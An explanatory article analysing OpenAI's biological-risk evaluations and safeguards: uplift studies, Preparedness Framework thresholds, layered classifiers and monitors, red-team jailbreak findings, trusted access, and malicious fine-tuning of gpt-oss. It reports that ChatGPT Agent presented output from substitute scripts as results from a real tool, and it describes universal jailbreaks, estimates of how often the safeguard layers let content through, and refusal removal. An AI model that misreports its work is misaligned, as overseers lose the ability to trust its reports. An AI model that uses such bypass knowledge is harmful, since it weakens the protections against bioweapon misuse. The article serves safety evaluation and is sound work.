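# OpenAI's position on biological safeguards for closed models and open-weight releases

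## How does OpenAI decide that a model is biologically dangerous?

Most language models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, are closed, meaning that people use them through an OpenAI product or programming interface (API) while the trained parameters, or weights, stay on servers that OpenAI controls. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights, run the models on their own hardware and retrain them.

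The difference between closed and open-weight models matters a great deal when a model might help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI can train a closed model to refuse, screen questions and answers on its servers, ban accounts, and fix a weakness soon after somebody finds it. Few of these protections remain once someone downloads the weights. That person can train the refusals away, and OpenAI can neither see what they ask nor recall the copies. The danger of an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on what it can do, including after retraining, while the danger of a closed model also depends on how well its protections hold. In both cases, OpenAI first has to measure what the model can do.

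The usual measure is uplift, the improvement a person gains from a model over what they could do with other resources. The result can depend heavily on which resources are used as the baseline. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10 novices in 100 could complete some dangerous task with textbooks and a search engine, 30 could do it with AI models already on the market, and 32 could do it with a new model. The new model enables 22 more novices than textbooks and search do, but only two more than existing models do, so developers who agree on these numbers could still disagree about whether to release it. The two comparisons roughly correspond to absolute risk, the total risk a model poses whatever else is available, and marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

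### The GPT-4 study

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported OpenAI's first large measurement of biological uplift, a randomised study of GPT-4. Of the 100 participants, 50 were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were at student level, with at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4, then compared them within each group. Anyone assigned to use the internet alone who used a generative AI tool faced disqualification.

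Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, divided the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and wrote a task for each. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Participants wrote answers to all five tasks in random order. OpenAI then measured accuracy (whether an answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the unwritten know-how needed to carry them out), innovation, time taken and how hard the participant found the task. An outside expert with a virology doctorate scored the first three against a rubric, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The human graders did not know which answers came from people with access to GPT-4.

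The students used the standard GPT-4, while the experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, under supervision at a secure site. Versions trained not to refuse are called helpful-only models, and OpenAI uses them throughout its testing.

Access to the model raised experts' average scores on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. Students' scores rose by 0.25 and 0.41, respectively. OpenAI found no gain in innovation or speed, and no clear change in how hard people found the work.

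The study can't show whether experts benefit more than students, because the experts used a model that rarely refused and the students used the standard one. One automated check found refusals in about 10% of the student conversations and 1% of the expert ones, and OpenAI noticed students spending a fair amount of their time trying to get past the standard model's safeguards. The completeness gains also deserve less weight than the accuracy gains. Language models write at length, while someone searching the web may find a detail and not record it, so part of the difference may reflect what people wrote down rather than what they found.

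None of the gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI described them as "at most a mild uplift". The data do not establish that GPT-4 made no difference.

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. By convention, a probability below 5% counts as significant. OpenAI ran one-sided tests, which look only for improvement, on every metric for each task and cohort. With five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts, that made fifty tests, which at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average even if the model were useless. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This makes false alarms less likely, but it also means the tests will probably miss real effects unless they are very large.

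OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure. The wording does not make clear which cohort this refers to. If it refers to the experts, whose gain was larger, the observed gain must have been at least about 0.47 standard deviations, because nothing smaller passes an uncorrected test with 25 people per arm. But the correction exists to discourage picking out one measure after seeing the results, and OpenAI does not report having chosen total accuracy in advance. The footnote seems best read as suggestive but inconclusive evidence of a real effect.

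The small sample adds to the problem. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a true effect four times in five. For a one-sided 5% test with 25 people per arm, the smallest effect that meets this standard is approximately

$$d = (1.645 + 0.842)\times\sqrt{2/25} \approx 0.70$$

standard deviations, where 1.645 is the cut-off for the test and 0.842 is the allowance for 80% power. That is a big effect. The average person with GPT-4 would have to outscore about three quarters of the people without it. And this is before any correction. If OpenAI divided by all fifty tests, the cut-off rises from 1.645 to 3.09 and the detectable effect to about 1.1 standard deviations, and a true effect of 0.7 would then go unnoticed nearly three times in four.

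OpenAI acknowledged most of this. It wrote that its sample allowed it to detect only very large effects, and that standard statistics are designed to avoid false positives, though for a tripwire a false negative may be much worse. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its chosen level of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI called the effect sizes for the experts' combined tasks moderately large.

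Some of the other limits may have led the study to understate what the model could do. GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools, and participants worked alone in supervised sessions of at most five hours. The time limit probably mattered least, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish and the median time was about three hours. The most serious limit is that every task was written. During the study, OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to obtain online than it had expected, yet bioterrorism remains rare. It inferred that laboratory access and expertise are more likely to be the bottleneck, and a written test does not measure how well a model helps with either.

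### From written answers to the laboratory

Two studies from 2026 show that success on written tasks can differ greatly from success in practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also taken four of the sets, and the novices with models outperformed them on three.

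*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a very different result from the laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked on five tasks that together stand in for a method of building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

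The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, though those percentages come to about four people with AI and five without. By the same calculation as before, a one-sided test on groups of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI roughly tripled the completion rate, from 6.6% to around 20%. The trial makes an enormous effect on the whole workflow unlikely for those models and users, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

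The finer-grained results also suggest that the models helped. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language account of the study, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures of progress. The same people contributed to all 17, so the measures are not independent, but the pattern would be odd if the models were no help at all. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement, with a wide interval.

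The fourfold gain on computer-based tasks presumably shrank so much in the laboratory partly because lab work takes manual skill, which advice conveys poorly. Novices may also not get the best out of the models. Zhang found that the models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial recalled that OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial tested whether scores like that carry over to novices doing laboratory work, and with mid-2025 models they mostly did not.

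There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this trial. The models it tested are well over a year old, and OpenAI has released much stronger ones since. The organisers also supplied a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find. It is also unclear how uplift in a trial translates into danger in the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They had very little history to go on, but their estimate suggests that even a large effect in the laboratory would mean a smaller, though still alarming, change in risk.

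### The thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the policy it uses to measure dangerous capabilities and decide which safeguards a release needs. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, one of which combined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could release a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing one only if that grade was high or below. It planned to determine this grade by repeating the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place.

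In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped that method, which the company called flawed. A model that refuses test questions still has the underlying ability, and a determined user may get past the refusals. OpenAI now first judges capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, then judges the safeguards separately.

The revised framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It replaces the four grades with two thresholds. For biology and chemistry they are:

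- High: the model can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The comparison is with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
- Critical: the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to the agents US health authorities rank as most dangerous. A model also qualifies if, connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

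OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it requires safeguards during development too, and it commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company tests mainly for biological ability and treats the result as an indicator of chemical ability too, since it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

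OpenAI's 2025 thresholds are simpler than its 2023 ones, and Critical is harder to reach. In 2023, a model counted as High if it helped an expert develop any novel threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI reasoned that weak novel threats give warning of catastrophic ones. In 2025, a novel threat counts only at Critical, and only if it is highly dangerous. A model also counted as Critical in 2023 if it enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known threat. Such a model would now presumably be High, the same as one that helps only people with some training.

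The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so the comparison excludes other companies' chatbots, and a rival's release cannot make OpenAI's model look less capable. In the invented example above, OpenAI would record an uplift of 22 people, not two. This makes the High threshold closer to a measure of absolute risk than of marginal risk, although the framework separately lets OpenAI consider rivals' models when it decides how much protection to require. The experiments do not reproduce the baseline exactly, because their control groups used the internet as it stood at the time, with several more years of material on it. This would tend to understate uplift relative to 2021.

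The word "meaningful" is a harder problem. After the GPT-4 study, OpenAI admitted that nobody knew what increase in access to information would be dangerous, and the 2025 framework gives no number either. The threshold also concerns whether novices could actually create a threat, which no one can ethically test, so OpenAI has to rely on proxies.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It sets "indicative thresholds" for these tests in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical. The published framework does not list the scores. If more evidence seems necessary, OpenAI can commission "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (specialists probing the model for dangerous help), outside evaluations or wet-laboratory studies. Testers try to approximate the most that a capable attacker could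 extract, so they use the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software and the version that does not refuse requests. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

OpenAI describes the final determination as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, so a score above the cut-off does not settle the matter. This is sensible given how crude the proxies are, but outsiders can check little of it because they have neither the cut-off scores nor a rule for weighing scores against other evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, makes a related complaint that the document isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI does not specify how much assurance it needs that its safeguards work.

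OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document on legal duties in California and the European Union, repeats the High and Critical biology thresholds as Tiers 2 and 3. It says OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Automated tests suit this cautious rule well. A model that fails questions a useful assistant would have to answer probably can't give a novice much help, but a high score proves much less, as the laboratory trial showed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company's models were approaching the High biology threshold by June 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High.

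Under these criteria, OpenAI can therefore classify a model as High because it is no longer confident that the model is safe without protections, even if it has not shown that novices can build weapons with it. The laboratory evidence suggests that a rule based on written scores will tend to trigger early. That is probably better than triggering late, given how severe the harm could be.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, weighs all this. It reviews a report on the model's capabilities and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. When a model is at High, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards and recommends deployment, further testing or stronger protection. The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members, makes the final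 decision and may act without the group's participation. A safety committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Outside experts may contribute evidence or opinions, but they have no veto under the framework.

Version 2 still appears to be the latest published text. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the companion document in May 2026. That August, after one of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the company's new Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Notebookcheck reported that Astra stayed at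 High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes planned changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training as well as deployment, but announces no change to the biology thresholds.

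## What protects a closed model that OpenAI treats as High in biology?

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology, the threshold at which a model can meaningfully help novices. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) argues that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough. The company had already put early versions of its safeguards on models it considered below High, such as o3, and used that experience to improve the safeguards.

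ChatGPT Agent, which came out a month later, was the first model OpenAI treated as High. It belonged to the same family as o3 and could browse the web, run code and read files from a user's connected accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated it as High because earlier models were already "on the cusp" and several recent gains, though each looked minor in isolation, could together push a model past the threshold. This reasoning seems sensible, since a company that only compares each model with its predecessor might never see a jump big enough to act on.

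### The evidence about ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI would not have had to make the decision on the test scores alone. On 108 questions about diagnosing mistakes in published laboratory protocols, the helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent scored highest of the models OpenAI compared, but all of them scored below both the median of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%) and the scientists' consensus score (54%). On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models, though even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the human average of 40%. On a third set, about the unwritten know-how behind each stage of making a threat, every model beat the 80th-percentile score among human experts (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%).

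Eight staff members of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, found that ChatGPT Agent performed about as well as o3, except on tasks where it could retrieve and combine many sources, where it did better. They picked ten very hard questions that depended on literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Ten questions chosen this way are a poor measure of how much the model improved, but the result suggests that the improvement came from better search. The model also failed in ways that would hinder an attacker. When it could not run a specialised biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results.

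OpenAI then gave seven outside experts three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and thought it would most help graduate students and researchers moving from neighbouring fields. Less experienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's errors of detail could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts did worry about resourceful, persistent novices. Still, this is stronger evidence that the model helps people with laboratory experience than that it helps the novices in OpenAI's definition of High.

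Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, thought the classification was probably right and perhaps late. In AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, he pointed to o3's strong results against expert virologists and complained that OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not already provide meaningful uplift. The complaint is fair, because if the threshold lay somewhere in a run of small improvements, OpenAI had little basis for confidence that o3 had not already crossed it.

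Stein-Perlman also observed that OpenAI's safeguards had become "load-bearing" for the first time with ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI was now saying that the product was safe because its protections worked, whereas it could previously say that its models weren't capable enough to be dangerous.

### How the layers work

OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts to map the steps to a biological weapon and consider where a model would help most. It concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently, over weeks or months. It designed the protections with two kinds of attacker in mind: novices trying to create known biological threats, as its High threshold requires, and experts, whom its advisers considered a further concern.

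It then sorted biological content into three categories. Weaponisation covers help with no likely legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers practical help with self-replicating agents that could serve vaccine research as well as an attack. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not directly equip anyone to do laboratory work. The layers use these categories as follows:

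1. Refusal training: OpenAI trains the model to refuse all weaponisation requests and to keep its answers on dual-use topics too general to act on.
2. Topical classifier: a fast model checks whether a piece of text concerns biology at all. If it does, the text goes to the next layer.
3. Reasoning monitor: a slower model works out which category the content falls into and blocks what users should not see. Together with the classifier, it covers all ChatGPT Agent traffic and checks users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.
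4. Account bans: automated systems and human reviewers look for people seeking biological weapons, ban them and try to stop them from returning under new accounts. In extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police.
5. Rapid repair: a team looks for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer forbidden requests) in its own traffic and on social media, and pays selected researchers who report them. It then reproduces each one and patches the gap.
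6. Security of the weights: OpenAI restricts access to the trained parameters, limits what can leave its systems and watches for theft, including by insiders.

All the other layers depend on the last one, because a thief with a helpful-only copy would have something close to an open-weight model with no protections. OpenAI also published the least about this layer. Stein-Perlman noted that the company did not clearly say whether it had met its own High security standard, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

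### How much gets through

OpenAI did publish figures for the first three layers. Recall, in the table, is the share of relevant content that a layer catches.

| Layer | What OpenAI tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Adversarial prompts from experts with biosafety-relevant doctorates | 0.879 safe answers |
| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 safe answers |
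| Topical classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic | 0.960 recall |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases that biologists had labelled | 0.838 recall |

On the expert prompts, training alone therefore failed 12.1% of the time, compared with 22.1% for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not treat as High. A 12.1% failure rate is still far too high for OpenAI to rely on training alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that the layers fail independently, and that each figure applies to the same prompts. An unsafe answer is blocked only if the classifier flags it as biology and the monitor then recognises it as dangerous, which happens with probability 0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.804. The share of expert adversarial prompts that would get a dangerous answer through is

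$$0.121 \times (1 - 0.960 \times 0.838) \approx 0.024,$$

or about 2.4%. An attacker would need about 42 attempts, on average, for each dangerous answer. Someone who needed ten such answers would have to send more than 400 prompts, nearly all of which would fail and many of which would presumably leave evidence for OpenAI's reviewers. On these assumptions, the bans do a lot of the work.

But there is good reason to doubt that the layers fail independently. A prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to get past the model's training may also get past the monitor, which is itself a language model. If every prompt that defeated the training also got past the other two layers, the figure would be 12.1%, five times as high. It could also be lower than 2.4% if the monitor were strongest where the training was weakest. OpenAI's published figures don't show which is the case.

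Failures can also be correlated across questions. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Someone who found one would not need 42 attempts for each answer, and could keep using it until OpenAI noticed. This is why OpenAI made universal jailbreaks the core of its safeguards work, and why an average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk from the most capable attackers.

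The test sets also differ. OpenAI measured the classifier on ordinary traffic and set its cut-off to achieve recall of at least 0.95 there, so 0.960 may overstate how well it performs against someone deliberately hiding the subject. The monitor's test set included examples that an earlier version had missed, so 0.838 probably understates how well it does on ordinary dangerous questions. The 2.4% is useful for seeing how the layers combine, but not as an estimate of the product's leak rate.

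High recall also brings false positives. On the monitor's difficult test set, about a third of what it flagged was acceptable content. OpenAI accepted this, saying that it would sometimes block legitimate use to catch more of the dangerous exchanges.

### What the attackers found

OpenAI asked 16 experienced red-teamers, all with biosafety-relevant doctorates, to get dangerous help from a pre-release version of the product. They made 179 submissions. They considered 110 of these unsafe and flagged the rest for review. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it either patched each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it does not say how many fell into each group, so readers can't tell how many were real leaks.

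The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent over four rounds of testing and repair. OpenAI patched all seven. The institute had seen the monitor's private reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which made its job easier than a real attacker's. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of protection but not all. FAR.AI thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

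Patching the seven attacks left fewer for criminals to find, but the attacks also show that skilled people could find universal ones against early versions, so it is hard to know how reassuring this should be. OpenAI did not publish how much effort each attack took or whether they became harder to find as testing went on, which would be the best evidence about how many remained. Stein-Perlman made much the same point, and thought the weakest part of OpenAI's case was its assumption that users could not persistently jailbreak the system. OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release. It argued that finding one would be difficult, that bans would deter people and that it could respond quickly to any that became public, which leaves a gap for jailbreaks that their discoverers keep secret.

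The bans are even harder to assess. OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement system, and its reviewers identified and banned every active red-teamer. This shows the process works on people who send a concentrated stream of dangerous requests. Stein-Perlman expects real attackers to use several accounts, and OpenAI has not published how often it catches people who do.

OpenAI also ran an experiment with novices, contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes about creating biological threats, one with search engines but no language model and the other with ChatGPT Agent. On one subject, people with ChatGPT Agent averaged 50.5% and people without it 44.7%. On the other, people with it averaged 36.9% and people without it 37.8%.

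OpenAI designed this experiment to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which would put the average person with ChatGPT Agent ahead of about 73% of those without it. It then tested whether the effects exceeded that size, and obtained p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values so close to 1 mean the observed effects were well below 0.6. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence against a large effect, but much weaker evidence against a smaller one. Combining the published margins of error for the first subject gives a gain of 5.8 points, plus or minus about 9. The true gain could be zero, or nearly 15 points, which is a third of what people scored unaided.

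The participants also used the product with its safeguards on, so their results are evidence about whether the protections work, but little evidence about how much the model could help a novice without them. OpenAI cites the experiment as evidence that users can't gradually piece together dangerous knowledge from answers that each look harmless. A one-hour quiz is too short to support that claim, since OpenAI expects a real attacker to take weeks or months.

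### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

In August 2025, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 family, as High too. The system card again described this as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. OpenAI also trained the GPT-5 models with "safe-completions", a method that rewards a model for giving as much help as is safe. Older training mostly taught models to choose between complying and refusing.

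GPT-5 was also available through the API, where one developer's application may pass on requests from thousands of people. OpenAI sees only the developer's account, and banning it would cut off all of them. OpenAI therefore let developers attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that it could act against one person. It also reserved the right to withhold an answer until the monitor had checked it, and to withdraw access from developers who tried to get around the safeguards.

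By July 2026, OpenAI routinely treated its new models as High in biology. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied that classification to all three models in the family, including the fastest and cheapest. However, the protections did not improve as steadily as the models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, the flagship, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models from any developer refused over 90%. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly, so it was not refusing indiscriminately.

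The current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for High from those for Critical, the higher threshold. OpenAI concluded that Astra was High in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, agreed, without much confidence, that it probably did not deserve Critical. Astra scored slightly lower than the previous model on the tests for High and slightly higher on those for Critical.

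Some of the evidence about Critical is necessarily hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI asked two pandemic scientists to test whether a version without safeguards would devise new biological threats when given vague, open-ended prompts. Their findings are secret, but *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their overall verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative threats. Another test measured how much of a multi-week laboratory project Astra could do alone in simulation, using harmless organisms. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on that test would be concerning.

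SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of the model, including one with the biological classifiers turned off. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in one high-risk class, but the early Astra variant refused 2.1%. In some cases it substituted a harmless example and kept helping, which is better than direct help but could still teach someone a dangerous method. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, four days after it received access. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request even with the classifiers off.

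Versions with the full production safeguards refused all these requests throughout, because the outer layers blocked them. A test of only the finished product would therefore have given a perfect score, even though one layer was almost entirely missing for that class of request. This is a strong argument for testing each layer separately and for letting outsiders do it before release. SecureBio also pointed out that the outer layers may not always be in place, since an attacker might get past the classifiers and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers.

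OpenAI knew which class of request had failed, so a perfect score on the same test after the repair does not show that refusals had recovered for other kinds of request. Mowshowitz notes that the company had separately seen Astra and its sibling model Sol become less resistant to jailbreaks during development, and had adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Both episodes suggest that refusal training does not automatically carry over from one model to the next, and that OpenAI has to check it again each time.

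### Trusted access

The protections that hinder attackers also hinder vaccine researchers, who may need the detailed help that OpenAI withholds from the public. OpenAI addresses this with trusted access, which gives vetted users a less restricted model. It announced the idea in June 2025 and now offers it mainly through GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life sciences research. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended access to selected developers of biological defences, and to US government and allied partners working on public health. Early users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

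OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much the safeguards can vary. OpenAI treats the model as High but trains it to answer sophisticated biology questions, while still refusing malicious requests that would meaningfully enable weaponisation. Before granting access, OpenAI checks that an applicant has a legitimate research purpose, sound governance and good security. Approved organisations must limit the model to staff who need it. No automated monitor blocks answers in real time, but OpenAI monitors for misuse afterwards and can withdraw access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published that October, again lists trust-based access first among the safeguards.

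This is a reasonable trade for most users. A known scientist at an accountable institution is much less likely to be planning an attack than an anonymous member of the public, and has more to lose. The remaining danger is misuse by an insider or by someone who takes over an approved account. They may well have the laboratory skills that novices lack, and the model would give them dual-use help that the public version withholds. Because nothing blocks answers in real time, OpenAI's reviewers might notice the misuse only after the person had the answers they wanted, when withdrawing access could only stop further help.

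## How did OpenAI conclude that gpt-oss could be released?

OpenAI couldn't withdraw access to gpt-oss after releasing it, so it had to decide beforehand whether the models were safe to release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced an open-weight model in March 2025, but in July the company postponed it indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. On 5 August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model fits on a single high-end graphics processor, so it can run without a data centre.

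Both models refuse dangerous requests by default. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often estimated the potential for harm by measuring how reliably the released version refused. Refusal rates help predict what ordinary users will see, but are of little use for predicting what an attacker could do after retraining the model. On a set of long written questions about making a biological threat, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

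### The simulated attacker

OpenAI published the study behind that result, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, on the day of the release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set out to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and then measure how dangerous it was. They wanted to know how capable an attacker could make the model, and how far its capabilities would exceed what people could already get from other models.

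OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Expertise probably limits this attacker more than money does. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4.2 million, within the attacker's budget. The knowledge and experiments needed before a successful training run are harder to buy.

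OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices. Few novices could retrain a model this way, but they would only need to download a copy that someone more skilled had retrained and shared. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, so it makes sense to assume a skilled attacker even when the worry is about unskilled ones.

The study does not cover the worst imaginable attacker. METR, which reviewed the method before the release, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result, which other people then develop further. None of them needs to start with bad intentions, and their combined investment could exceed what OpenAI assumed. METR's review did not cover this possibility.

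Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They also trained it to do better at biology, including by making better use of the web. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing, so the specialised training seems to have contributed less. An attacker with much less money might therefore get most of the same benefit, but a richer attacker might not gain much more from the same methods.

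### What the retrained model could do

The researchers mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss compared on OpenAI's four internal biology tests.

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
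|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about making a threat | Above the approximate baseline (20%) | Behind | Within noise of all three |
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the consensus answer (80%) | One point ahead | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published laboratory protocols | Below the median (42%) | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
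| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) | Behind | Clearly ahead |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and in the results OpenAI reported for the model card, o3 scored higher on that test too.

The retrained model did well on questions about knowledge but did poorly at diagnosing why an experiment had failed, which is closer to what a novice in a laboratory would need. The test on unpublished protocols is probably the better evidence of this weakness. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, so a model could not have memorised them. But with only 52 questions, a model that scored 30% would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. Only 12 experts set the human baseline, so the 80th-percentile mark depends on the scores of a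 few people.

SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and probed the models by hand. Overall, it judged that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers, but was generally better than the DeepSeek model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this retraining. The comparison with o3 supports that conclusion only if o3 was below High, which Stein-Perlman had questioned a few weeks earlier. The poor results on laboratory troubleshooting support it regardless of o3's rating.

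OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, but this conclusion depended partly on timing. When OpenAI began comparing models, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open-weight rival, and the retrained gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the comparison. OpenAI tested them and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, with no single open-weight model consistently ahead. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss before those two models appeared, the same scores would have been weaker support for its conclusion.

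The researchers wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. In the abstract of the version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they say they came to believe that the net new harm "is limited".

### Which way the comparisons are biased

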